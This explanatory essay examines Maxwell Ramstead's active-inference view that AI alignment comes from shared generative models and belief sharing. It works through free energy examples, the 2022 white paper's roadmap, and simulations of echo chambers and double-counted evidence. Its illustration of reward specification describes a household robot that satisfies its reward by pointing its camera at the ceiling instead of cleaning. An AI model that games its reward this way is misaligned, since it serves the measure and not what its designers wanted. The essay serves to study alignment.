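# Maxwell Ramstead's view of AI alignment as shared generative models and belief sharing

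## Active inference and the problem of alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting a capable AI system to act as the people who build and use it want. Most research on the problem concerns how to give the machine the right objectives. Maxwell Ramstead, a philosopher and theorist of active inference, instead argues that humans and machines become aligned when they model the world in common terms and can exchange beliefs about it. He has made this argument in co-written papers and interviews, usually briefly and while discussing another subject.

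The usual approach to alignment is reward specification, in which designers express what a system should do as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does or brings about. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to maximize the expected sum of those numbers. The weakness of this approach is that the numbers are the system's only information about what the designers want. Suppose a household robot earns a point for every minute in which its camera registers no dirt. It can earn points by cleaning the floor, but pointing the camera at the ceiling takes less work and also satisfies the reward function, even though the designers wanted a clean floor.

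Brown (2026), in *Screaming in a windowless van*, quotes a blogger named Sam on the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at any cost. According to Sam, the reward reflects what the machine's creator asked for, but the steps the machine takes to earn it do not, "because the reward is underspecified". Designers can add penalties for bad steps, but only for the ones they have thought of. Other researchers also ask what the machine will pursue, but they use the term motivations rather than reward. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, discusses what he considers the highest-stakes version of the problem in those terms.

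Ramstead came to the subject from the study of culture, to which he applied the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that anything that persists in an environment must come to model it. At the VERSES AI Research Lab in Los Angeles, he was corresponding author of *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), a white paper first posted in 2022 that proposes building AI on active inference. He later co-founded Noumenal Labs, where he works with Jeff Beck, Candice Pattisapu and Jason Fox. *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025) calls a common format for representing the world "a prerequisite for authentic alignment" between humans and machines. In September 2026, the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) listed him as co-founder of the company and honorary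 research fellow at University College London.

The company's current business is more practical than its white paper. According to Austin Startups' *Noumenal Labs*, the company uses active inference in robotics, collects training data from people who steer robots remotely, and has its first commercial partnership in vegetation management.

### Generative models and variational free energy

Active inference is a theory in which perception, learning and action all serve to make an agent's observations probable under its own model of the world. Lyons and Gottfried explain the parts of the theory with a blind tasting in *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* (2026), and this section uses their example.

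A taster has a glass of Chablis and wants to know whether it comes from a cool year or a hot one. The vintage is a hidden state because she can sense only its effects, such as an aroma of citrus or ripe pineapple. Her knowledge of Chablis makes up her generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden states *s* and the observations *o* they cause. The model has a prior, p(s), which is her belief about the vintage before she sniffs, and a likelihood, p(o|s), which is how probable each aroma is given each kind of year. Her belief after sniffing is the posterior.

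In an example with invented numbers, she starts out 80% confident that the year was cool and gives a hot year the other 20%. She thinks 10% of cool years and 60% of hot years produce pineapple aromas. Then she smells pineapple. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a cool year and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a hot one. Dividing each by their sum, 0.2, gives posteriors of 0.4 for cool and 0.6 for hot, so she now leans towards a hot year but isn't sure.

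The model also includes her preferences for naming the wine correctly and for drinking a clean wine rather than a corked one. Active inference expresses these as probabilities too, called prior preferences. The outcomes she wants are the ones her model treats as likely for her.

Two vintages make for an easy sum. A realistic model has to cover grapes, regions, cellar methods and everything else that might explain an aroma, and then the total by which Bayes' rule divides runs over far too many combinations to compute. So the agent works with an approximate posterior, q(s), and adjusts it until a quantity called variational free energy is as low as it will go. In the notation of *The Criticality of Consciousness*, a neuroscience paper on active inference, the quantity is

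F = KL[q(s)||p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. Here it measures how far the agent's current beliefs have moved from its prior. This is the complexity term, and it raises F more the further those beliefs move. E_q is an average weighted by the agent's current beliefs, so the other term, accuracy, is the average log probability that those beliefs give to what the agent has observed. Because of the minus sign, higher accuracy lowers F. The results for the taster's options after smelling pineapple are as follows.

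| Her belief that the year was hot | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (she ignores the pineapple) | 0 | −1.94 | 1.94 |
| 0.6 (Bayes' rule) | 0.38 | −1.23 | 1.61 |
| 1.0 (she jumps to certainty) | 1.61 | −0.51 | 2.12 |

Ignoring the evidence adds no complexity but explains the aroma badly, while jumping to certainty explains it best but adds too much complexity. F is lowest when the taster's belief matches the one given by Bayes' rule. There it equals the surprise of the observation, −ln 0.2 = 1.61, where 0.2 is the probability that her model as a whole gave to pineapple. No belief can make F lower, which is why Friston and colleagues call variational free energy an upper bound on surprise. Learning reduces the same quantity more slowly. If the taster goes through many bottles whose vintage she knows, she will revise the one-in-ten and six-in-ten figures.

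Lyons and Gottfried say that they are modelling behaviour, and that brains need not literally compute free energy. This caveat matters less for a machine, since an engineer can write down the distributions and program the machine to minimise free energy.

Active inference is still disputed as a theory of living minds. In an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, said neuroscientists now find it fairly uncontroversial that brains predict their sensory inputs. The claim that the same machinery also produces action is more contested, and he compared the state of the mathematics to quantum physics in the 1920s. In the abstract for his University of Twente lecture, Ramstead concedes that the free energy principle has in some respects "yet to live up to the hype".

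### Choosing between plans

Variational free energy scores beliefs about observations that the agent already has. If the wine smelled muted on the first sniff, the taster can only explain that fact. She can still swirl the glass, though, and change what the next sniff brings. To choose among such plans an agent needs a score for observations that have not happened yet, and this is expected free energy:

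G(plan) = −(expected log preference + expected information gain)

Expected log preference is the average log probability, under the agent's prior preferences, of the outcomes the plan might produce. It is never positive, and it gets closer to zero as the plan becomes more likely to produce what the agent wants. Expected information gain is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's current beliefs about hidden states and the beliefs it would hold after the plan's observations. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The agent favours plans with low G.

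Suppose an agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. Plan 1 yields A with probability 0.9 and gives the agent no information, so its total is its expected log preference, 0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or −0.36. Plan 2 yields A with probability 0.5, for an expected log preference of −0.92. But it also provides 0.6 nats of information, nearly the 0.69 needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers, which raises its total to −0.32. G is the negative of the total, 0.36 for plan 1 and 0.32 for plan 2, so the agent picks plan 2, which has the lower G.

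An agent that cared only about getting A would have chosen plan 1. The active inference agent gives up some of what it wants in order to learn something, but only while there is something to learn. Once it has learned what it can from plan 2, the 0.6 disappears, the comparison becomes −0.92 against −0.36, and the agent returns to plan 1. This requires no separate parameter for curiosity. Lyons and Gottfried point out that the balance between learning and getting what it wants comes from what the agent knows, what its actions can reveal and how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others.

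Plan 2 is only slightly ahead, though. In Lyons and Gottfried's formula for turning scores into choices, a plan's probability is proportional to e^(−G) if the agent has no prior habit either way, so plan 2 gets only about 51%. The result is also sensitive to the preferences, since raising the preference for A from 0.80 to 0.82 and changing nothing else puts plan 1 ahead.

### The goal as a probability

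The agent's goal in that calculation was a probability distribution, 0.8 and 0.2, rather than a reward function. This distribution is part of the generative model, as are the agent's beliefs about the world. Friston and colleagues describe prior preferences as scores for how likely it is that "this would happen to me", and they treat reward learning as a special case. Ramstead's argument about alignment depends on goals being part of the model, because agents who come to share a model might then come to share goals too.

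Filan raises an objection to Kulveit about calling a goal a probability. A mismatch with the world is supposed to change the belief if it involves a belief, but the world if it involves a desire, so it is unclear how one kind of thing can do both. Kulveit gives the example of a person who predicts that he will shortly be holding a cup of tea. His hand is empty, so the prediction is in error, and he can remove the error by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup. He picks up the cup because some predictions do not change to fit the evidence. Evolution has fixed the body's expectation about its own temperature, for instance, so a person who is getting cold cannot just update that expectation and has to warm up. Researchers call such an expectation a "fixed prior", a term Kulveit thinks is very unfortunate. He traces much of what people want to a few of these priors, together with what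 each person has learned about how to satisfy them. Without any, he says, an active inference system would explore a little and otherwise try to make its surroundings more predictable, with no drive to do anything useful.

Evolution gave animals their preferences, but a designer must supply an active inference agent's in advance, because such agents generally cannot learn what they ought to do. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) report in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have given this choice hardly any attention. To see how much it matters, they gave agents the task of moving from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right, and specified that goal in four ways. The preference was either hard, with nearly all the probability on a single square, or soft, with the probability spread out according to distance from the target. It also either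 stayed the same throughout or changed at each step to lead the agent along a series of intermediate squares.

Ten agents of each kind played 200 rounds. The agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals all reached the corner in every round from the eighth onwards. Agents without intermediate goals took longer to learn, and their success rate fell sharply around round 50 before recovering to 60% or more in most rounds. But they also found all six routes to the corner and learned more about how moves on the grid work, which Torresan and colleagues suggest could help them cope better if something blocked a path. Even on a nine-square grid, the way the goal was written changed both what the agents did and what they learned.

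In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno Bote (2026) compared active inference agents with agents that have no preferences over outcomes and act only to keep as many future paths open as possible. In small simulated worlds with uncertain food sources, the agents without preferences moved between sources, sometimes feeding and sometimes exploring. The active inference agents mostly stayed close to one source, which scored well for them on both preferred outcomes and information.

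Torresan and colleagues note that when researchers test active inference agents in environments made for reinforcement learning, they commonly define the environment's reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. Many researchers thus avoid having to choose the preferences themselves. The agent's goal is then part of its generative model, as the theory requires, but it still leaves out whatever was forgotten by whoever wrote the reward function.

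## Ramstead's case for alignment through shared models

A designer who writes a machine's goal as a probability can still forget to include things. People cope with incomplete instructions because they have already learned most of what others want, usually without being told. Ramstead's papers, read together, suggest that machines could do the same. He and his co-authors first developed the idea to explain human culture, then applied it to AI in the white papers of 2022 and 2025.

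### How people come to share a model

Someone who moves to London soon learns to stand on the right of an escalator, often without being told. In *Thinking through other minds* (Veissière, Constant and colleagues, 2019), Ramstead and his four co-authors argue that people learn norms like this one by taking part in a culture's practices and inferring what others expect. In the terms of active inference, the locals' expectation is a hidden state, and the row of people standing on the right is an observation it causes. Once the newcomer has inferred the rule, she follows it, and her behaviour becomes evidence for the next person who arrives. They also make the stronger claim that other people's expectations are the main regularities humans rely on to predict and organise behaviour.

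Ramstead and other co-authors then asked why people try to align their minds with one another's. They proposed that natural selection has given humans a prior belief that other people's minds resemble their own, because other people are similar creatures living in similar environments. This belief works as a prior preference, so people look for evidence that it is true, which they get mainly by communicating. When speakers discover a misunderstanding, they repair it, which makes their minds more alike and so helps make the belief true.

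Studies of infants fit this account. Babies begin pointing things out to others at around nine to twelve months in every culture researchers have studied. They seem dissatisfied if an adult ignores the gesture or fails to look back and forth between the baby and the object. Apes raised by humans sometimes point for people too, but only to get the person to do something for them, such as fetch an object out of reach. Infants therefore seem to want the shared attention itself. This is good evidence that they are motivated to share states of mind, but it does not show that the motive takes the form of a probability in a generative model.

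The same work describes how common ground saves effort, because people who already share more need to say less. A speaker can say "Santa Claus" to a listener who grew up with him, but has to describe a jolly old man in a red suit who brings presents to one who did not. This explains why nobody has to warn a human cleaner against smashing the vases, since the cleaner fills in what the instruction leaves out. A machine with the same background could fill it in too, though this is an extrapolation from work about people.

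The proposed preference would need to be designed carefully in a machine, however, because an agent that wants evidence of agreement can get it by coming to understand people or by avoiding questions whose answers might reveal disagreement. The household robot that points its camera at the ceiling similarly avoids evidence that the floor is dirty.

### The enactivist objection

Enactivism is the view that minds consist in skilled interaction with the world rather than in building up internal representations of it. Theory of mind is the psychologists' name for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to other people. Hipólito and van Es (2022), in *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference*, object that Veissière and colleagues try to hold on to both and end up in a contradiction. They reconstruct the argument like this:

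1. Social cognition is enactive and embodied.
2. The people engaged in it cannot grasp it directly.
3. Whatever people cannot grasp directly, they must infer.
4. So people must infer enactive and embodied social cognition.

According to Hipólito and van Es, the argument depends on two hidden assumptions, that social understanding comes down to mental representations with explicit content and that people are born with the concepts and logical tools they need for inference. Enactivists reject both, so someone who accepts the first premise as an enactivist can't also accept what the rest of the argument requires. Hipólito and van Es add that there is little to infer in a live exchange, because the participants create its meaning together as they go. Infants take part in such exchanges long before they have a language to theorise in. On this view, describing infants as scientists who test hypotheses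 about their parents mistakenly treats them as observers of the exchange.

The best available reply predates the objection. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argued that other writers had systematically misrepresented generative models by confusing active inference with theories centred on the brain, such as predictive coding. The paper's subtitle states that active inference is enactive inference. Friston and colleagues illustrate how little having a model can involve in the 2022 white paper, where they write that the interior of a rock "knows" that its environment is well below the melting point of rock. If a rock can carry information about its surroundings in this sense, then a person can infer what others expect without sentences in the head or an inborn set of concepts. This removes both hidden assumptions and therefore the contradiction.

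Others had already made arguments that support this reply. Gallagher and Allen (2016), in *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition*, distinguished an enactivist account of predictive models, which they call predictive engagement, from accounts in which the brain holds internal Bayesian models. Hipólito and van Es also keep active inference, using it as a tool to model social understanding as a kind of synchronisation between people. They deny only that the model's parts must exist in the people it describes.

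So the charge of contradiction probably fails. But if having a model requires so little, then two people who move in step share a model simply because they move in step, and the shared model cannot explain why they do. The white papers on AI call for machines with explicit beliefs, so they need a more demanding notion of a model. The work on culture therefore supports the AI proposals less than the common vocabulary suggests.

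### From reward to shared goals

In *TTOM in action* (2020), their reply to commentators, Veissière, Constant and Ramstead described their aim as partly prescriptive. They wanted to show how tools built to explain brains could be applied to societies and cultures. The 2022 white paper applied those tools to machines. It has twenty authors, with Friston first and Ramstead second, so its wording is not Ramstead's alone.

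Friston and colleagues begin their argument about goals with reward, describing a reinforcement learner as an agent with a very precise preference about reward and very imprecise preferences about every other outcome. The more precise a preference is, the fewer outcomes it concentrates probability on. Living things have many precise preferences at once. Their examples are not being eaten and not being embarrassed, which they contrast with a mild preference for coffee over tea in the morning.

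The household robot illustrates the difference, with invented numbers. A fast plan always gets the floor clean but breaks a vase. A slow plan keeps the vase intact but leaves the floor dirty one time in ten. The two plans are equally informative, so the choice depends only on the robot's preferences, which give a clean floor a probability of 0.99.

| The robot's preference about the vase | Fast plan | Slow plan | Choice |
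|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact 0.5, broken 0.5) | −0.70 | −1.16 | Fast |
| Precise (intact 0.99, broken 0.01) | −4.62 | −0.48 | Slow |

The figures are expected log preferences, so the machine chooses the plan whose figure is closer to zero. Friston and colleagues describe the change as a move from maximising a single reward to satisfying many constraints at once. But a reward function with a large enough penalty for broken vases would have produced the same choice, and in both cases someone had to think of the vase in advance. Having many preferences helps with alignment only if the machine can acquire the right ones.

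The white paper states that "shared goals emerge from shared narratives, which are provided by shared generative models". A shared narrative is the part of a generative model that several agents share and use to predict the world and each other. Friston and colleagues cite a source for this claim but do not derive it. They presumably rely on preferences being part of the generative model.

Whether shared goals follow depends on which parts of the model the agents share. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) gives the model of an agent that can take another's perspective, and the basic structure is

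P(o, s, π) = P(s₀) P(π) ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, uₜ) ∏ P(oₜ | sₜ)

Here π is a plan, uₜ is the action it prescribes at time t, and the products run over the time steps. The agent needs a starting belief about hidden states (D), knowledge of how states change when it acts (B), and knowledge of how states cause observations (A). The model also includes the agent's preferences over observations (C). Two agents with identical A and B would agree completely about how the world works, but they could still have different preferences. They would share goals only if they also shared C.

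One way a machine could learn about C is through curiosity. Friston and colleagues expect agents that model one another to become curious about one another, and they write that a truly intelligent generative AI would want to know what its users are likely to select. They would see AI taking the initiative to ask people questions as progress towards genuine intelligence. Expected free energy gives such an agent a reason to ask. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to care about the vase or not. A question that settles the matter would provide 0.69 nats of information, so the robot will ask before it cleans unless asking has a serious drawback.

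The most attractive part of the case is that the designer no longer has to decide in advance how much the vase matters, because the robot can find out. But the designer still has to build a robot that models the owner's wishes as a hidden state and prefers to act on what it learns about them.

### Sympathetic intelligence and the roadmap

Agents that learn from each other need a medium, and much of the white paper is about what it should be. Friston and colleagues compare the state of AI to the Tower of Babel, because most systems have to learn to categorize the world from scratch and cannot pass on what they know. They doubt that English can serve without modification, because systems trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts for language models often produced unintelligible strings. This suggested to them that the language models of 2022 did not use English as people do. They want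 a protocol by which agents send each other probabilities, marked with the part of the shared model they concern and the place they come from. They point to a working group at the engineering standards body IEEE that is developing open standards of this kind.

Alignment takes up one three-sentence paragraph near the end. The first sentence defines the problem as aligning "our value systems with those of hypothetical conscious AI agents". The second classifies this as a problem of sympathetic intelligence, the ability of agents to share parts of their generative models, take each other's perspective and understand the world similarly enough to act together. The third is an open question about whether a network of such agents would amount to a new collective mind.

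The definition is oddly narrow, because a robot that films the ceiling to earn its points is misaligned whether or not it is conscious. The paper also treats alignment as a case of sympathetic intelligence without arguing that an agent with this broader ability would be aligned.

Friston and colleagues argue that people could query a system built on explicit generative models and examine its inferences afterwards, which would help them find and measure bias. But they also write that concerns about bias and power "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means", and that society will probably also need new policies, regulation and ethical norms.

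The white paper ends with a roadmap of five stages. The revised text of January 2024 gives these timeframes:

| Stage | What the system does | Proof of principle | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0: Systemic | Maps inputs to outputs so as to optimise a fixed value or cost, as deep learning does | Existing AI | None |
| S1: Sentient | Updates beliefs and plans for both information and preferred outcomes | Established | 6 months |
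| S2: Sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will come to believe if it acts | Established | 1 year |
| S3: Sympathetic | Models its users and other AI systems, and takes their perspective | Provisional | 2 years |
| S4: Shared | Forms a collective with people and other sympathetic systems | Aspirational | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means only that a system responds to sensory impressions, and Ramstead and his coauthors stress that they are not claiming it is conscious. They equate S2 with what most people call artificial general intelligence, and S4, roughly, with superintelligence. They place alignment at sympathetic intelligence, one stage after general intelligence. On their schedule, generally intelligent machines would therefore exist for about a year before any machine could take a person's perspective, a consequence for safety that they do not discuss.

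S3 was due in January 2026, counting from the January 2024 revision. *Empathy Modeling* appeared a month later. It builds on a perspective-taking method that Riddhi Pitliya, who co-wrote the white paper, published with colleagues in 2025. Researchers were thus still working out the basic model of an empathic agent at about the time such an agent was due on the roadmap.

### From protocols to physics

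Ramstead is the first of four authors on the Noumenal Labs white paper of February 2025, which addresses the grounding problem, the question of how a system's internal representations come to stand for things in the world. Ramstead and colleagues argue that people and machines can understand each other only if they represent the world in a common format, which they call a prerequisite for authentic alignment. In their conclusion they write that common ground "enables mutual understanding and alignment", which sounds like a larger claim, because something can be necessary for alignment without coming close to producing it. The paper's arguments bear mostly on whether a common format is necessary.

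Those arguments begin with the free energy principle, according to which a single-celled organism must model the chemistry around it to persist, and a human being must model a world of medium-sized objects. Ramstead and colleagues infer that human thought is built from simple physical models. For example, a person who sees someone throw a rock toward water expects it to follow an arc, hit the water and make a ripple. More complicated thoughts come from chaining such models together. They see science as a more exact version of this thinking, so they argue that engineers can use scientific models of everyday objects as a template for machines that think like people.

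The argument is weakest where it infers that a system has a particular kind of model because the system persists. A rock also persists, and nobody thinks it divides the world into objects. The free energy principle alone therefore cannot establish that human thought is object-centred. Ramstead and colleagues cite better evidence from developmental research, which found that children have good intuitions about physical objects from a very young age.

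Ramstead and his co-authors do not think language can provide the common format, because most species get by without it and people's explanations of their own behaviour are among the least reliable data psychologists collect. They add that physics advanced only once scientists had a mathematical language more precise than ordinary intuition. They call current AI systems "word models, rather than world models", because these systems map data of every kind onto words.

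Ramstead and colleagues propose objects in place of words, and they define an object by its Markov blanket, the set of variables that separates it statistically from its surroundings. Everything an object does to the rest of the world passes through this boundary, so a good model of the boundary is as useful as a model of the whole. In their example, someone who knows the temperature, pressure and density of a volume of gas can predict its effect on its surroundings without knowing where any particle is. They also want to describe all interactions in the same terms, as mechanics does with forces. A machine that understood two objects separately could then predict how they would interact, even if it had never seen them together. Ramstead and colleagues expect such a machine to explain its behaviour in terms that people can follow, because it would break a situation into the same parts as people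 do.

In an interview with his colleague Jason Fox in June 2025, Ramstead compared large language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of the things outside. The models work on text and images, which are records of the world, and never interact with the world itself. He and Fox described their alternative as a marketplace of specialised models, which engineers could combine and load onto robots as each task required.

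The common ground Ramstead wants has changed. In 2022, he and his co-authors focused mostly on protocols for exchanging beliefs between agents. By 2025, he wanted builders to give machines a human-like model of physical objects from the start. One reason may be that a protocol is of little use if agents understand the states in their messages differently. A shared physical model would define many of those states.

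It would not cover everything people share, though. In 2019 Ramstead and his co-authors held that humans rely above all on other people's expectations, and the 2025 white paper discusses those much less than objects and forces. A robot with good intuitive physics can predict that a vase will break if it falls. To learn that the owner would mind, it also needs the kind of inference about other people that the earlier work described.

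## How belief sharing works and when it misleads

The robot's owner could also tell it about the vase. This is belief sharing, in which one agent's probabilities over hidden states become evidence for another agent. Ramstead's case for alignment relies on belief sharing to bring people and machines to a common view of the world. Agents that share beliefs often learn faster than they could alone, but they can also make each other nearly certain of something false, depending on what they send and whom they listen to.

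### Six people and an elephant

In the white paper, Friston and colleagues explain belief sharing using the example of a person in a dark room with an animal. Alone, she feels her way around and touches a tail, several legs and eventually a trunk, growing more confident that the animal is an elephant. If five friends join her and call out what they feel, the group reaches the same conclusion much sooner.

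According to Friston and colleagues, this is "not quite" the same as one brain with twelve hands. The six people need a shared generative model, with common notions of a trunk, a leg and a tail, and a language for reporting them. Each person also has to separate what is true of the room, such as which animal is in it, from what is true only of her, such as the position of her hands.

Suppose two of the friends start out thinking the animal is equally likely to be an elephant or a horse. One touches a thick leg and the other touches bare, wrinkled skin, and each observation favours an elephant by 3 to 1. Alone, each friend would put the probability of an elephant at 0.75. When they pool their evidence, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. Multiplying is correct only if the two observations are independent once the animal is known, so that what one friend feels doesn't help predict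 what the other feels. If both had touched the same leg, the odds should have stayed close to 3 to 1.

Friston and colleagues propose to build such systems as factor graphs. A factor is one part of a probability distribution, and multiplying all the factors together gives the full generative model. An agent can hold separate beliefs about what an object is and where it is, since knowing one is little help in working out the other. Each factor is a node in the graph, and the lines between nodes carry the messages that update beliefs. An agent is a cluster of nodes within a much larger graph. It reasons by passing messages within its cluster and communicates by exchanging messages with other clusters. Two agents can communicate only where they have copies of the same factor. In the dark room, all six people have a factor for the kind of animal, so they can exchange messages about it.

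A message lists a probability for every possible state, so it conveys the sender's uncertainty as well as her opinion. A report of "elephant 0.99, horse 0.01" changes the listener's beliefs much more than "elephant 0.75, horse 0.25", and a report of 0.5 for each does not change them at all.

The white paper's rule is that an agent that cannot listen to everyone should pick the message with the greatest expected information gain. Suppose a woman in the room is undecided between elephant and horse and has time to hear one person. She thinks a friend's reports are right 90% of the time and a stranger's 60%. The expected information gain is then 0.37 nats from the friend's report and only 0.02 from the stranger's, so she listens to the friend. Friston and colleagues call the choice of messages, in principle, "a solved problem". But the rule uses her own estimates of reliability, so she still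 listens to the friend even if the stranger is the better informant.

### What agents gained by sharing

In *Federated inference and belief sharing* (2024), Friston, Parr, Ramstead and eight colleagues simulated three sentinels keeping watch for a predator. The sentinels sit back to back, and each can see about a third of the horizon. They cannot see motion, so they infer it from successive positions, and they can tell friend from foe only at close range. All three constantly broadcast their probabilities for where the visitor is, how near it is and whether it is friendly.

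In the main run, the visitor circled the sentinels for eight time steps. The first sentinel saw it immediately and broadcast where it expected the visitor to be next. The other two adopted that belief, although one could not see the visitor until the third step and the other until the fifth. Friston and colleagues then replayed the same movements with communication switched off, and the third sentinel remained unsure until the fifth step. However, the first sentinel did slightly worse on the third step with communication than without it, apparently because the other two distracted it.

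Those sentinels had a common code from the start, so the researchers also tested whether agents could acquire one. A newcomer that knew none of the calls learned almost the whole code in 32 episodes by seeing and hearing the same things as an experienced sentinel. After newcomers had replaced all three sentinels in turn, the code was nearly unchanged. Three agents that started with random codes had also largely developed a common one after 128 episodes. However, its calls meant different things from the original sentinels' calls, so the two groups could not have understood each other.

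This result follows partly from the design, because Friston and colleagues gave the agents a prior belief that their world should be precise and predictable, which favours codes with one clear meaning per call. In *From joint attention to shared symbols*, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026) reached a related result with images as well as toy data. When agents attended to the same object from different viewpoints, exchanging words could align their private categories.

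People may not be able to read a code that agents invent for themselves. Friston and colleagues present this as a possible advantage for privacy, since only agents with shared beliefs could decipher the messages. It would be a drawback for alignment, because the common ground is supposed to include people.

The sentinel paper's best evidence for belief sharing comes from a novice that understood the calls but could not yet interpret what it saw. When it could hear the two experienced sentinels, it needed about 64 episodes to make inferences as good as theirs, but without hearing them it was still unskilled after 512. However, the researchers had given the experienced sentinels accurate models, and a novice would have learned from mistaken teachers in the same way.

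Agents can also share beliefs without a code. In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) put two agents in a maze where they had to press the same button, red or blue, and could communicate only by watching each other move. The short routes to the two buttons took three moves and differed only in the last. When only one agent knew the right colour, it took a five-move route that revealed the goal earlier, and its partner worked out where to go. When neither agent had a strong preference, they settled on a colour by watching each other.

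In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) had two agents search for food on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent had its own target and one it shared with its partner. The pair did better when the agents could infer each other's beliefs, and better still when they could also align their goals.

In the maze with no preferred colour, the agents only had to agree. The sentinels also have to be right, because if all three agree on the wrong location, they will miss the predator.

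### Counting the same evidence twice

The two friends in the dark room have both reached odds of 9 to 1. If they keep talking but touch nothing more, and each treats the other's odds as new evidence, each will multiply 9 to 1 by 9 to 1 and arrive at 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988, even though neither has learned anything new about the animal. They can avoid this double counting if each sends only the evidence she has gathered since her last message.

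| Stage | Odds if they send their full beliefs | Contrary 3-to-1 observations needed to return to even odds | Odds if they send only new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 3 to 1 (0.75) | 1 | 3 to 1 (0.75) |
| First exchange | 9 to 1 (0.90) | 2 | 9 to 1 (0.90) |
| Second exchange | 81 to 1 (0.988) | 4 | 9 to 1 (0.90) |
| Third exchange | 6,561 to 1 (0.9998) | 8 | 9 to 1 (0.90) |

The first exchange does no harm because both friends started at even odds, so each friend's belief reflected only her own evidence. By the second exchange, each friend's belief includes what the other told her, and she sends that information back. If the animal is really a horse and the first two touches were misleading, every further exchange makes the mistake harder to correct.

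The sentinels cannot hear their own calls, because Friston and colleagues wanted to prevent double counting. But an agent's belief can still come back to it as part of another agent's report. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that agents who share beliefs this way take on each other's priors as well as each other's evidence, and they compare the resulting consensus to a "hive mind".

Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, showed what can go wrong. They know the method well, since Tim Verbelen worked on both papers. They write the update in logarithms, where multiplying becomes adding:

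new belief = own prior + own observation + (other's prior + other's observation)

If the two agents have similar priors, the sum counts the same prior twice. Çatal and colleagues examined this effect in simulations where agents searched for an object on a network of locations. In one, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13, and the researchers restricted their movement so they could not find out. The agents grew steadily more confident anyway, which the researchers call an echo chamber.

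In another simulation, four agents began with a strong belief that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually visited the location and repeatedly failed to see the object there, but they still could not rule it out. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt. An agent's sensor reported the object 80% of the time when it was there and 20% of the time when it was not, so each failed look counted 4 to 1 against location 1. If the other three agents each reported 9 to 1 in favour, their combined messages would count 729 to 1 in favour, far outweighing the agent's own observation.

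*Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* applies a similar idea to shared psychotic disorder, in which two people hold the same delusion. In this model, a person's beliefs depend on her senses, her prior expectations and her partner, and the disorder begins when the partner's influence dominates the other two.

As a remedy, Çatal and colleagues propose leaving the prior out of the message. Each agent sends only a likelihood, meaning how probable its latest observation would be for each possible location of the object. The receiver can then use this information as if it came from an observation of its own. With this change, the same starting conditions produced neither the echo chamber nor the self-doubt. The researchers also compared the methods across every combination of starting positions and object locations, with five runs of each. Agents that shared likelihoods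 found the object about as often as agents that shared full beliefs, and both did better than agents that did not communicate.

Sending only likelihoods still requires the agents to be honest and their observations to be independent. Two people who touch the same leg would count the same evidence twice. The remedy also suits machines better than people. An engineer can program a robot to send likelihoods, but an owner who says the vase is probably valuable is reporting a belief. She may not remember how much of it came from her own experience and how much from a neighbour.

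### Whom agents choose to hear

The agents in those simulations heard everyone, but the agents in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022), which Ramstead co-wrote, chose whom to read. The simulated network had 15 agents and two competing ideas. At each of 100 steps, every agent posted a hashtag for one of the ideas and read one neighbour's post. The agents chose that neighbour by expected information gain, but the researchers gave them a prior belief that like-minded neighbours post more reliable information. An agent with this bias seeks out neighbours who agree with it because it expects to learn more from them.

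The researchers varied the strength of the bias and the probability that any two agents were neighbours, running each of 225 combinations 100 times. They measured polarisation as the gap between the strongest and weakest belief in one of the ideas at the end of a run. Sparse networks often split into two camps at every level of bias, because agents with few contacts had little chance to hear the other side. Denser networks split less often, but with a strong enough bias, most runs ended in polarisation even when any two agents had an 80% chance of being neighbours. Polarisation also rose when agents formed habits of returning to the same neighbours.

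Albarracin and colleagues expected less polarisation among agents who thought their neighbours often changed their minds, since such agents have more reason to keep checking on everyone. But when the bias was weak to moderate, the simulations showed more polarisation among these agents. The paper's discussion still describes expecting neighbours to change their minds as a protection against echo chambers, which its results do not support.

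Nothing in the simulated world makes either idea true, and the agents observe only each other's posts. Even in the runs that ended in consensus, the agents became confident about a question that has no answer. The simulation therefore cannot test whether dense networks make agents more accurate.

In *Small steps for mankind*, Kastel, Hesp and colleagues (2023) started with a near consensus instead. Of their 50 simulated agents, 49 accepted the prevailing idea to varying degrees, and one held a rival idea and never gave it up. Each simulated day, every agent chose someone to talk to, influenced by habit, a preference for agreement, and curiosity about agents it had not met recently. The rival idea spread, and the population split into two groups of roughly equal size whose members preferred to talk among themselves.

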